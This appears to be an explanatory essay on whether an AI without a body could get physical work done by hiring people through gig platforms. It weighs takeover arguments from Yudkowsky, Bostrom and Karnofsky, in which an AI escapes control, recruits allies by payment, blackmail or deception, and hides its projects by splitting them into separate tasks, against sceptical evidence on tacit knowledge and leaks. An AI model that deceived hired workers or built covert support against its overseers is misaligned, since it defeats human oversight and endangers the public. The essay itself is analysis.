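# Can an AI without a body get physical work done by hiring people?

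## What it means to act through hired people

An AI without a body can get physical work done by paying people to do it. It can post a job on a website, choose an applicant, send instructions and transfer money. How far this replaces a body is an open question, and the answer matters for judging what advanced AI could do, for good or harm, before robots become good at ordinary manual work.

The question arises because software and robots have advanced at different speeds. AI agents are systems that use tools such as email, browsers and payment accounts to pursue a goal over many steps. People increasingly hand them whole tasks, according to *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how such handovers go wrong. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, describes businesses using agents to automate their workflows.

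Robots lag well behind people at physical work. In *Where Autonomy Works* (2026), a task-by-task review for the research institute Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain found robots delivering food in several cities and picking goods in warehouses. Most handling and assembly was still in the laboratory, and the machines typically worked three to ten times more slowly than people. The closest example to furniture assembly they could find was a robot that positioned planks while a person drove all the screws. For Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026), a reporter asked the roboticists behind two leading humanoids whether their machines could manage any staircase or doorway. One answered "Not reliably", and the other didn't think the problem was totally solved.

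Newer results narrow the gap. In *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026), Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues at Apple let a general-purpose AI model steer a robot arm directly, with no training on the tasks. It succeeded in 104 of 108 real tabletop trials, while the better of two specialist systems succeeded in 49. But a successful trial took 280 seconds on average, 211 of which were spent waiting for the model to reason. Putting a bowl on a plate took about eight minutes and worked seven times out of nine. The researchers say the approach is not yet practical. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), Huang, Zhao and colleagues ran ten models through a different mix of benchmark tasks, and the best completed 47.8% of those that required handling objects. OpenAI's Astra completed 80.3% of the planning tasks but only 41.8% of the handling ones. Control models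 built specially for robots did worse in *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), where none passed 30% on any of the common-sense handling tasks, and success fell to zero when the object sat inside a container. An arm fixed in front of three cameras can also do far less than a person who can take a bus across town.

Moravec's paradox is the observation that programmers can bring a computer to an adult's standard at draughts far more easily than to a toddler's standard at seeing and moving about. The roboticist Hans Moravec, who described it in 1988, argued that natural selection had far longer to refine perception and movement than abstract thought, which has had perhaps a hundred thousand years, so the older skills are intricate but feel effortless. Some computer scientists doubt that the paradox predicts anything and suspect that it mostly reflects which problems AI researchers chose to work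 on. Whatever the reason for the gap, while it lasts, the easiest way for software to get a parcel carried up a flight of stairs is to pay a person to do it.

### Who does what

A disembodied AI acts only through computers and networks and controls no robots. Engineers call the part of a system that acts on the physical world, such as a robot's motors and joints, its actuator. A disembodied AI's actuator is a hired person. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that an agent which hires someone gains that person's ability to drive, move objects and deal with other people face to face. The requester is whoever posts the task and pays for it, whether a person or an AI agent.

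A witting worker knows what a task is for and who ordered it, while an unwitting worker does it without knowing its real purpose or who is behind it. Unwitting work need not be sinister. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, reported that somebody in Porto earned €9 for walking slowly in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and filming it, though the listing gave no reason for the task.

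Tomašev and colleagues point out that ride-hailing and logistics firms already use software to allocate jobs to workers and measure their performance. Software can now also be the paying customer.

### Platforms, contracts and payment

A gig platform, such as TaskRabbit or Fiverr, is a website or app that matches requesters with people who do single paid tasks. The requester searches worker profiles, or posts a job and picks from the applicants. The platform carries messages, handles payment, takes a cut and publishes ratings. RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, adds a software connection that lets AI agents do the hiring themselves.

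Remote contracting suits work that takes weeks, such as bookkeeping or building a prototype. The requester agrees on a scope, a price and a schedule with a freelancer or small firm it may never meet, and pays by invoice or on completion of each stage. Contractors also tend to ask more questions, since they want to know who the client is before committing weeks to the work.

When the worker and the requester are strangers, the worker is reluctant to start before seeing money, and the requester is reluctant to pay before seeing work. Escrow solves this by having the requester deposit the fee with a third party, often the platform, which pays the worker once the requester or an automatic rule accepts the result.

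Cryptocurrency is digital money that moves between accounts called wallets on a shared ledger, without needing a bank. Most cryptocurrencies swing in price, which makes them awkward as wages. A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency whose issuer aims to keep its value fixed, typically at one US dollar. A program can send one about as easily as it sends an email. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* and Qazinform's *AI now hires humans for physical world tasks* describe stablecoin payouts on RentAHuman. Becher (2026), in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, reports that workers there can also receive ordinary money through the payment processor Stripe.

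### Six steps to a photograph

Suppose an AI agent has to find out whether a shop is still in business, and offers a stranger $25 to photograph the front of it. The errand is realistic. On its front page, *Hire humans for any task*, the hiring platform RentAHuman suggests sending someone to inspect a storefront. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) reports a median price of $25 per worker across 303 listings collected from the site. To get the photo, the agent has to specify the task, find a worker, pass identity checks, pay and instruct the worker, and verify the result.

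Even for an errand this simple, nobody can list every condition on which success depends, a difficulty that AI researchers call the qualification problem. The agent can give the address, ask for daylight and a legible sign, and set a deadline, but the shop may have moved two doors down, or scaffolding may cover the sign. A photograph of a lowered shutter on a Monday morning would meet all the listing's requirements and still not show whether the shop is in business.

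To find a worker, the agent searches profiles by location and hourly rate, or posts the job and waits. When this fails, it is usually because no one replies, either because no one lives close enough or because no one will cross town for $25. Jobs that attract applicants may not get done either. Qazinform mentions early RentAHuman jobs that reportedly drew several applicants, none of whom completed the work.

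A platform, bank or payment firm may ask who the requester is. Many of these checks stem from know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which legally require banks and similar firms to establish who their customers are. An AI agent has no passport or date of birth to provide. If it works for a company that holds an account in the company's name, the check is a formality. Without such a backer, the check can stop the errand before a worker starts it.

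The $25 goes into escrow before the work and is released afterward. A worker who doubts that the money will arrive has no reason to set off. But if the only condition for release is that a photograph has arrived, the worker could be paid for sending any photograph.

The agent still has to instruct the worker after hiring them. The photographer may find the street closed, or the shopkeeper may come out and ask what the picture is for. The photographer then messages the agent, and the job depends on a quick and sensible reply. Tomašev and colleagues describe a related hazard, known in aviation and medicine as the authority gradient. The more experienced party assumes knowledge that the other lacks and gives incomplete instructions, and the junior party hesitates to object. An agent that has never stood on a pavement, directing a worker who knows only what it has told them about the job, seems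 likely to make the same mistake.

Verification means checking from a distance that the worker did the task correctly. On RentAHuman, as Becher explains, the worker typically uploads a photograph with a time stamp or location tag, the agent reviews it, and acceptance triggers the payment. Photographing a shopfront is about the easiest task to verify, since the photograph is both the proof and the product. Even so, workers can fake photographs. Small (2026), in *A DoorDash Driver Was Fired for Using AI to Fake Food Delivery*, reported that a driver for the American delivery platform accepted an order in Austin, marked it as delivered at once and sent an AI-generated picture of the food at the customer's door. The customer could show that the door in the picture looked nothing like his own, but a requester who has never seen the real door has much less to go on. Large companies are deceived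 too. Fortune's *A DoorDash driver says he helped steal more than $2.5 million* (2025) reports that a former driver pleaded guilty to conspiring to collect that sum from DoorDash for deliveries that never took place.

### What each side cannot see

Economists have a general account of the faked delivery. In the principal–agent problem, a principal hands a task to an agent whose interests differ from the principal's own and who knows things that the principal cannot see. (The economists' "agent" is the worker. An AI agent that hires someone is, confusingly, the principal.)

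Some information is hidden from the requester before the hire. A careful photographer and a careless one may have much the same profile, and a requester who can't tell them apart may hire the careless one. This is called adverse selection. After the hire, the problem is moral hazard, which *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) explains as the rational temptation to cut corners when the principal cannot observe effort. The photographer can see whether the lights are on and whether customers are going in, but the requester sees only one picture, perhaps taken from a passing car.

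Human employers can pay by results, inspect the work, keep good workers on, and dismiss or sue bad ones. A disembodied AI can do several of these things. If it hires someone to take a photograph, it can withhold payment until the picture arrives, and it can hire a second photographer and compare the results. It can also use ratings. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) treats reputation as a way both to inform employers and to discipline workers. The AI can't turn up in person, and in practice it can't sue unless a person or company acts on its behalf.

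How much this matters depends on the task. Tomašev and colleagues use the term verifiability for the difficulty and cost of checking a result. A requester can delegate to almost anyone if the result is easy to check, but otherwise needs a trusted worker or a lot of oversight. It is easy to check whether a photograph shows the right shop, at least with older pictures of the same street for comparison. Checking whether an electrician has wired a cabinet safely is harder, because a photograph of the closed cabinet door doesn't show the wiring.

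The worker also lacks information. Mehta and Deshkumar found that workers on RentAHuman see a task's description but not its aim, and cannot reliably tell whether a person or a program is hiring them. A requester can deliberately exploit this through compartmentation, splitting a project so that each worker sees only one part. Businesses do the same for ordinary reasons, such as protecting trade secrets. Tomašev and colleagues observe that tasks needing little background are the easiest to split off and give to less trusted parties.

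Compartmentation also makes workers less able to make up for gaps in their instructions. A photographer asked only for a picture of a shop's front will take it and go home, but one who knew that the requester wanted to find out whether the shop still trades might walk round the corner and find the notice about new premises on the side door. The less workers know, the more the requester has to specify, and the more the requester has to do to spot mistakes and fit the pieces together.

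### One task, a long project, and secrecy

People who argue about AI hiring workers often conflate three questions: whether an AI can get one task done, whether it can get a long project done, and whether it can do so without anyone finding out. Evidence on one of these questions can be of very little use in answering the others.

When a single task fails, repeating it costs little. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six steps works 95% of the time, independently of the others. All six then work about 74% of the time (0.95⁶). A requester willing to hire up to three photographers in turn gets a usable picture about 98% of the time. This assumes the requester can recognise a bad picture, which the Austin delivery gives reason to doubt.

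In a long project, small failure rates compound. If a project needs all forty such tasks to succeed, it succeeds only about 47% of the time, even with three attempts at each task. The odds can be worse in real projects, because tasks depend on one another and a hole drilled in the wrong place in week two may go unnoticed until week nine. They can also be better, because a competent manager orders spare parts, reworks the schedule, or hires an on-site supervisor. So neither strangers' willingness to accept $25 errands nor one botched errand establishes whether an AI could get a workshop built.

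All of these remedies conflict with secrecy. A second photographer who checks on the first makes the result more reliable but also learns something about the project, and a supervisor who understands the whole plan learns much more. On the same illustrative figures, the forty-task project would take about 53 hires on average. Each task has an exposure rate, which is the chance that it leads someone to report or uncover the project behind it. With open hiring, under a real and accountable identity, there is nothing to uncover, and the requester can tell the photographer what the picture is for. Covert hiring, which hides the requester or the purpose, has to limit either the number of hires or what the workers know, and both limits make a long project harder to finish.

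## The view that hired people are enough

Writers who expect advanced AI to be dangerous have long faced the objection that software can't do physical work itself. They usually answer that people will do the work for it, for money or for some other reason. The main sources for this argument are Eliezer Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

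All these authors are trying to show that AI could overpower humanity, and they discuss hiring as a step towards that. The four texts are also not independent. Bostrom reprints a scenario of Yudkowsky's, Karnofsky summarises Bostrom, and Yudkowsky co-wrote the most recent text.

### Borrowed hands

In a chapter drafted in 2006, Yudkowsky argued against the idea that an AI would be brilliant at chess and mathematics but helpless at everything else. He thinks people who hold this view are comparing a professor with a chief executive, when they should be comparing humans with mice. Persuasion, planning and social skill also come from the brain. To the objection that intelligence is no match for a gun or for money, he replies that intelligent creatures invented both, and that nothing about the claws or teeth of early humans suggested their descendants would drive tanks.

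Early humans had hands, so their history doesn't show what intelligence could do without them. Yudkowsky addresses this objection later in the chapter, in a scenario where the AI needs only one person whom it can reach online and pay, blackmail or fool into doing the manual work. The AI doesn't have to start from stone tools, because the world already has couriers, workshops and billions of people who work for a living.

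Bostrom makes this scenario part of a larger one, in which an AI starts out dependent on its programmers, improves itself until it is strongly superintelligent, and only then prepares in secret to take over. He therefore doesn't need to claim that an AI of ordinary human ability could recruit people unnoticed. He defines superintelligence, as *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* quotes him, as an intellect that greatly outperforms people in virtually every domain of thought. Such an AI would have what he calls cognitive superpowers, which in Karnofsky's summary include manipulating people, quickly making a fortune for itself or its human allies, and never attempting anything that people would catch in time. A reader's summary of the chapter on the Productivity Readers blog (2020) adds persuading whole countries to take a course of action.

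The list of methods had hardly changed by 2025. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI could get help by paying, blackmailing, tricking or just asking people. They add that an AI with internet access can do whatever a remote worker or hacker could do from a computer. They argue that people who believe the AI is stuck in a box fail to imagine it being even as resourceful as they themselves would be in its place.

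In an earlier chapter, Yudkowsky warns at length against predicting an AI's behaviour by imagining oneself as the AI. His argument here is consistent with that warning if the person in the AI's place only sets a minimum for what the AI could do. To borrow an example from the chapter, an engineer can show that a bridge will hold at least thirty tons without knowing its exact limit. Similarly, one can argue that a superintelligence could do at least as much as a clever person with a laptop without foreseeing what it would do. This minimum is less secure than it looks, though, because the person also has a passport, a bank account and a legal name, which an AI may not have.

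Yudkowsky and Soares also give some evidence that people already act on an AI's prompting. When OpenAI switched off GPT-4o, a model that tended to flatter its users, large numbers of them demanded it back, which surprised some of the company's researchers. AI models have planned an interactive storytelling event and invited people to it, and one model caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. So software can get people to act without paying them. But the crowd wanted to see a parade and the users wanted their chatbot back, so neither group was carrying out a task for someone else's purpose, let alone a series of tasks.

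### Numbers in place of genius

Karnofsky thinks AI could be dangerous without being superintelligent. On his blog, Cold Takes, he assumes an AI that can do anything a person could do working remotely from a computer, and no more. He then asks how many copies of it there would be.

Developing such a system takes far more computing than running it. Karnofsky draws on a report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and supposes that developing the system takes about 10³⁰ calculations, while running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second. The developer could then use the same amount of computing to run copies for a total of 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. That is equivalent to 300 million copies working for one year each. Karnofsky puts this at something like 5–10% of the world's working-age population, and more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google. He chose his figures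 for an AI that arrives around 2036, and he calls the example simplified. But even if the true number were ten times smaller, there would still be more than a hundred times as many copies as Google staff.

If he is roughly right, an AI that hired people would have enough copies of itself to supervise each worker with a separate one. The size of the workforce would depend on how many people were willing to join and how much pay they wanted.

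Karnofsky compares these AIs to a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about those people, and therefore about disembodied AIs too. The comparison is persuasive because it gives the same handicap to people readers already regard as capable. But it leaves open how they would get anything built on Earth, where they would need helpers.

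The helpers Karnofsky describes are mostly allies. AIs might win them over by manipulation, deception or threats, or by sincerely promising to treat them better once the AIs are in charge. They could reward these allies with valuable inventions or instructions for making money. The allies would then rent servers and acquire property, and the authorities could find it very hard to detect an AI's base that officially belonged to a human. Such an ally is a facilitator, a local person who lends a remote party an address, an identity, equipment or a bank account. Karnofsky adds in a footnote that AIs might make some purchases themselves, since a program can sign a contract digitally and wire the money if someone is willing to deal with it.

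In his account, allies have a role even in a world that has limited human-level AI to a small fraction of its computers. A single AI that escaped control could recruit a few people, make money and rent more computers, until its allies were running many copies of it. He suggests that this might look to an outsider like people renting servers for financial trading.

### The argument in premises

The authors don't set their reasoning out in steps, but it comes to something like this:

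1. The AI can get money.
2. Money buys labour from strangers.
3. The AI can split a project into tasks so that no worker sees its purpose.
4. The AI can plan the work and supervise many workers at once.
5. Therefore, lacking a body is no lasting limit on what the AI can do.

Getting money and supervising workers depend mainly on the AI's abilities, so both become more plausible as AI improves. Whether strangers will work for an employer they can't see depends on the strangers. A better AI can offer them more money or a better story, but it can't make them take the job. Splitting up a project depends on both, since the AI has to divide the work and the workers must not guess what it is for. Evidence about human employers who hid their identities can therefore test part of the argument now, before any AI can do the rest.

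Karnofsky expects each copy of the AI to have skills like those of highly paid scientists, software engineers and traders. People would probably pay an AI for such work too, but the AI may not be free to spend the money. If it trades shares for a bank, the profits go to the bank. To hire anyone for its own purposes, it would need the bank's permission, an account that the bank doesn't know about, or an ally to hold the funds.

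Strangers will certainly do harmless errands for money, since gig platforms depend on it. It is less clear how far this holds for work that is long, strange or risky, or for crime, which *The AI Criminal Mastermind* examines.

Proponents of this view say least about how an AI would split up the work to hide its purpose. Karnofsky expects AIs to trick some of their helpers, as do Yudkowsky and Soares in their supplement, but deceiving one person with one cover story is much easier than dividing a year's construction among people who never work out what they are building. Hiding the purpose matters only when workers would refuse or report the project if they understood it, so it isn't necessary for an ordinary warehouse or with allies who already support the AI's aims.

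The argument also relies on the unstated premise that an AI can hire and direct all the workers it needs from a distance, including someone on the site who would notice a foundation in the wrong place.

Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that the AI doesn't depend on any single way of getting things done, and they rely heavily on how many ways there are. Suppose that paying, blackmailing, tricking and asking each have a 30% chance of securing some essential helper. If the four succeed or fail independently, at least one works about 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). But the same obstacle may defeat them all. If only a handful of people can do the job and their employer watches them closely, threats and lies may fail for the same reason money does, and the chance that at least one approach works stays close to 30%.

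The word "lasting" makes the conclusion easier to defend, because hired people then have to be good enough only until robots take over the work. None of these authors has to claim that a gig worker is as good as a body. Karnofsky's AIs use their allies and money to build robots, among other things, and Yudkowsky and Soares think AI companies might, without any prompting, put their AIs in charge of fleets of robots.

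### What an AI would add to a human organiser

Yudkowsky and Soares liken the AI to crime bosses who ran their organizations from prison. These bosses show that someone can direct physical work without being present, but they are not a close match for an AI that hires strangers. An imprisoned boss usually has lieutenants outside who have known him for years, and people obey him partly out of fear, whereas a new requester on a gig platform has neither advantage.

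An AI would have other advantages to weigh against this. It could talk to a thousand workers at once, whereas a human organiser can hold only one conversation at a time, or perhaps two. A photographer who found the street closed would therefore get an answer in seconds. The AI could also monitor every job day and night, and reread a job's whole history before each reply. If it checked every conversation hourly, it would probably notice within hours that a reliable worker had stopped replying, which a tired manager might miss.

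An AI could hire people in most major languages without an interpreter. This saves money and, in a covert project, avoids having another person hear every conversation.

An AI's largest advantage may come from having copies that share a goal. A large human organisation needs layers of managers, and the principal–agent problem arises at each layer, where managers may skim money, protect their friends or talk to the police. Copies of one AI might need no pay or supervision, and Karnofsky thinks they could coordinate by opening email accounts and writing to one another. But he assumes the shared goal for the sake of argument, and copies of the same model can follow different instructions from different owners. Copies that do think alike are also likely to make the same mistakes, so a faked photograph that fools one would probably fool the rest.

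These advantages make the AI a better manager, but they do much less to change what a worker can see from the pavement or whether that worker calls the police. An unusually persuasive AI might also influence that decision, and persuasion experiments can test part of this idea.

### From a beer delivery to decisive power

An AI without a body can already get some physical tasks done by hiring people. Semafor, which links RentAHuman to old warnings about AIs that pay people to work for them, mentions an AI agent that was helping to run a convention. The agent noticed that the beer was running low and paid somebody to bring more.

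The strong conclusion is that an AI could use hired people to gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to get its way against everyone else. Karnofsky spells out that by defeat he means that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain all of us. To get there from the beer, the argument needs at least five more premises:

- The AI seeks that kind of power, or someone directs it to.
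- It can extend hired labour from single errands to long projects, such as building and running factories.
- It can keep its opponents from stopping the work, either by hiding it or by defending it.
- The work produces something that governments and other AIs cannot match.
- The AI can eventually do without the people it hired, or keep them working.

Karnofsky sets the first of these aside and assumes, for the sake of argument, that AIs do turn on humanity. He concedes that if everyone realised what the AIs were doing, people could attack or shut down the places that house most of the servers, so the AIs would first need a safe site of their own. Even then, he thinks, outsiders might see only AIs that wanted autonomy and behaved badly, and miss the scale of the threat. He answers the objection that rival AIs would keep one another in check by saying that AIs with different owners might side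 with each other against people. He also doubts that warning signs would save us, since revolutions can go from quiet to open fighting very quickly. These replies describe things that could happen but don't estimate how likely they are, and Karnofsky himself calls the detailed scenarios speculative.

The authors also differ in how much their scenarios depend on hired people. In Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's versions, the AI is so much more capable than people that a few helpers might be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that it might need only a couple of assistants with the right facilities. Success then depends almost entirely on the AI's capability, and very little on whether thousands of strangers would cooperate. Karnofsky's AIs are no cleverer than people, so they need property, factories and equipment, and many more helpers. A project that large is hard to keep secret. If each task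 has a 1% chance of exposing the project, a project of two tasks stays hidden 98% of the time, and one of 300 tasks about 5% of the time.

Evidence that large covert projects tend to fail would seriously weaken a plan that depended on large numbers of hired strangers, but would hardly affect the version with two assistants. It would only partly weaken Karnofsky's case, because hired people are one resource among several in the future he considers most likely. In that future, companies and governments have already put AIs to work throughout the economy, perhaps in control of robots and weapons.

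The premise about eventually doing without people is demanding. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra describes "self-sufficient" AI systems, which have their own factories, mines, chip plants and robots, and need no human labour, mental or physical, to keep increasing their numbers. Such systems could maintain and repair themselves even if a plague killed everyone, whereas an AI that still relied on hired people would lose its workforce and the people who keep its power stations running.

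## The view that hiring falls short of having a body

Sceptics can point to four weaknesses in hired labour. The employer depends on people, workers may lack skills that messages can't teach, the employer learns of mistakes late, and each extra worker is another person who might tell others about the work. Most of the relevant research is about physicists and weapons programmes, and only some of it applies directly to an AI that hires strangers.

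### Skill that instructions leave out

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that people know more than they can tell. Someone who rides a bicycle well, for example, can't describe balancing precisely enough for a beginner to learn it by reading. Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. *Learning to build the bomb*, published in Physics Today, defines it as knowledge that nobody has put into words or symbols, and that perhaps nobody can. An AI could interview experienced workers and write down what nobody had thought to record, but if part of a skill can't be written down at all, a worker who lacks it can't learn it from the AI's messages.

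For *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins interviewed physicists at seven British laboratories that were trying to build a gas laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. There was soon a considerable literature on how to build it, but nobody he spoke to had got one working from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or taken on someone who had worked there. Many failed after the first visit and had to go back. Nobody succeeded by learning from a middleman who had never built one. An AI that had read every article on the laser and questioned its makers, but had never built one itself, would be in the same position as that middleman.

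In a *Physics Today* Q&A, Collins later explained one thing that readers of the articles had missed. The circuit diagram was correct, but it didn't show that the wire from the capacitor to the top electrode had to be short. Readers naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long and its inductance (its opposition to sudden changes in current) too high for the laser to work. Anyone who had been inside a successful laboratory built a frame to hold the capacitor near the electrode.

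Instructions can also be stricter than the work requires. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes, got the impression that it had to machine them very precisely, and found this impossible. But another British laboratory filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. The makers could not have said in advance which details were important. One told Collins that he had four theories of how the laser worked, all contradicting one another.

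This evidence has limits. Collins allows that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without reading anything. And once somebody has noticed that the wire must be short, they can tell others in a single sentence, so some of the knowledge he found was only waiting to be written down. But an AI would need to know what to ask. Some of the physicists answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, which protected their secrets because visitors rarely knew which questions were important.

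MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, found a similar pattern in the history of nuclear weapons and in their designers' recollections. They argue that if design work stopped and nobody trained a new generation, the weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented, and anyone who wanted to build them again would have to rediscover part of the craft. In a summary for The Independent, they write that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller against joining Los Alamos, the new weapons laboratory, because he thought the bomb would be too simple to design. The laboratory eventually employed thousands of people, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. An AI that had learned its physics from text could easily repeat Wigner's mistake when it drew up a budget and schedule.

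Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) attributes more of the difficulty to organisation. She interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists and concluded that such programmes rarely achieved what their sponsors expected, however much money they spent. A lack of specialised knowledge held them back most, and their progress depended on how well their people created and shared it. Covert programmes were especially disadvantaged because the precautions that kept them hidden also kept colleagues from learning from each other.

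### Hiring people who already know how

One reply is that employers don't need the skill themselves if they hire someone who has it. The owner of a chain of bakeries may never have baked a loaf. Collins's own findings support this. He reports that anyone who had built the simpler version of the laser could build another in a few days, and that four of the twelve main transfers of knowledge he traced involved a person moving from one laboratory to another for a long period. A requester who wanted that laser would do better to hire one of its builders than to send a stranger the best possible instructions.

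This reply seems to me enough, in principle, for ordinary trades, because millions of people can already wire a cabinet or lay a floor, and a requester can ask to see their licences and earlier work.

Hiring is a weaker substitute for a body when few people have the needed skill. *Learning to build the bomb* asks where states seeking nuclear weapons would find their workforce if not among unemployed Soviet weapons scientists, and people with such rare experience are likely to ask who is hiring them. Buying equipment doesn't make up for the shortage. Libya bought centrifuges abroad but never built a working enrichment plant with them.

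When the work is new, there is nobody to hire who already knows how to do it. The Canadians built the first of these lasers by trial and error, after others had told them that the principle could not work. Someone has to acquire the skill, usually a group working side by side for months. Michael Aaron Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists an institution that can build and manage a large construction project among the requirements for a nuclear weapon. A requester can hire its members one at a time, but they still have to learn to work together.

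### Learning of mistakes too late

A carpenter who feels the drill begin to wander straightens it, but a director who receives a photograph that evening sees a hole that is already crooked. The delay costs more when more work depends on the mistake. Suppose a crew that does $800 worth of work in an eight-hour day puts up a wall in the wrong place, and everything built afterwards has to come down. A director who notices after an hour wastes $100 of work, and one who notices after a five-day week wastes $4,000.

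Live video shortens the delay. A worker can wear a phone on a chest strap, and an AI could watch the video all day. Workers also correct most small errors themselves. The carpenter straightens the drill without being told, so the AI only has to make slower decisions, such as where the next hole goes. In this respect a hired person may be better than a robot body. The robot arm that the Apple researchers tested spent about three-quarters of an average successful trial waiting for the AI model to reason.

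But a camera helps only with visible faults that the viewer recognises. It doesn't show how tight a bolt is or whether a motor smells hot, although the AI could post the worker a torque wrench and a thermometer. The ability to recognise faults is harder to supply. Even physicists who closely examined a working laser, with nothing hidden from them, missed crucial features. One of the Canadians told Collins that only previous experience had let him see that another laboratory's success depended on the inductance of its transformer, a part that people then thought insignificant. Video would have shown other people the transformer, but not that it mattered. Researchers have begun to measure how often AI supervisors miss such things.

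The other reply is that the AI can try again. This works for a $25 photograph and for other jobs that are cheap, quick and easy to judge. It works less well for a building's foundation, or when nobody can tell why the last attempt failed. One British group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, but the copy did not work. The group could not explain why and gave up.

### Help that can be withdrawn

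An AI that pays for an action doesn't control the person who performs it. The worker can go home, the platform can close the account, and the bank can freeze the money. This lack of control is relevant to a wider disagreement about whether a more intelligent AI would necessarily be more powerful.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that the word "intelligence" conflates capability with power, by which they mean the ability to modify one's environment (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, an account of a debate between Kapoor and the forecaster Eli Lifland, dkalish writes that people who fear superintelligence tend to assume that a more capable AI will become more powerful, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think that this depends on institutions, incentives and rules.

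The guide to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. The guide is mainly about how society adopts and controls AI, not about gig workers, but the need for a bank account is a good example of such a limit, because an AI doesn't get an account by becoming more capable.

An AI can replace hired workers who leave one at a time, but if it hires them all through one account, it can lose them all at once. Suppose it employs forty people, each with a 5% chance of leaving in a given month. It has to replace two a month on average, which is routine for an employer. If it hired all forty through one account, which the platform has a 5% chance of closing each month, the average loss from closures is also two workers a month. But the AI will probably lose nobody for several months and then lose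 everyone on the same day. Spreading the work over several platforms and banks helps, unless they share the same rules or act on the same warning.

Human power also depends on other people. A prime minister, for example, relies on others to collect taxes and guard the border. A comment beneath the forum post *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* argues that power goes to whoever is best placed to direct people's collective behaviour. On this view, an AI that was very good at directing people would have much of what matters about power, even without a body. But a prime minister's instructions carry legal authority, and officials who ignore them may lose their jobs. An AI working for a company can get some of that authority from the company. An AI acting against its owners' wishes would have to do without it or find someone else willing to provide it.

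Limits outside the AI may not last either. In *AI 2027*, the scenario Lifland co-wrote, the American and Chinese governments set up special economic zones with fewer rules to slow the adoption of AI. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can keep it safe through control alone. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

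A body wouldn't make an AI independent either. Robots need electricity, spare parts and space, and the owner of the building can lock them out. Unlike hired people, though, robots can't quit and don't wonder what the work is for. The dependence argument therefore shows that hired labour gives an AI less secure control than its own robot workforce would, but not that an AI with willing backers would run out of help.

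### Workers who talk, and workers who know nothing

Secrets become harder to keep as more people learn them. The physicist David Robert Grimes has modelled how the chance of a leak grows with the number of conspirators and the time they must stay silent. The reply is that an AI could hire workers who don't know the secret and so can't leak it.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom didn't know what they were helping to make. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who passed its secrets to the Soviet Union, did know what the project was for. But the project also had guards, censors, fenced towns and a wartime public that expected secrecy, none of which an AI hiring through a website would have.

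Keeping the project's workers ignorant also made them less effective. In his talk *Los Alamos from Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalled a group of young soldiers who ran calculating machines without knowing why. They solved three problems in nine months. Once the laboratory let him tell them what the calculations were for, they solved nine in three months, invented better methods and no longer needed supervision at night. This is one man's recollection of one group, but it fits Ouagrham-Gormley's account of covert programmes.

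Workers who don't know what a job is for can still describe an address, a delivery or a strange request, and an investigator who collects several such descriptions may work out what connects them. These workers also have less reason to keep quiet than conspirators, who may go to prison if they talk, and they may enjoy telling people about an odd job. Someone was paid to walk in circles outside Porto's city hall, and the errand ended up in print even though the worker may not have known its purpose. That listing was public and nobody seems to have been hiding it, but a requester with something to hide could not count on a worker not to mention the job.

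### Open projects and secret ones

Missing skills, late feedback and dependence on others limit any project. Secret projects also face a growing risk of a leak, and secrecy makes the other three limits worse. An open requester can advertise for the best electrician in the region and rely on contracts that a court will enforce if the company behind the AI signs them. It can also send a technician to spend a month with someone who has a working laser, whereas a hidden requester would first have to explain to both people who was paying for the visit.

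## The view that open hiring matters more than secret hiring

A third view is that how much work AI-run employers could come to direct openly matters more than whether they can hire in secret. Most employers don't hide who they are. A company that wants its windows cleaned gives its name, agrees a price and pays the invoice, and an AI with lawful work to offer could do the same.

This requires only that AI-run firms do well in business and that people want the jobs, so it could happen without a hostile AI or a plot.

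### Dependence by consent

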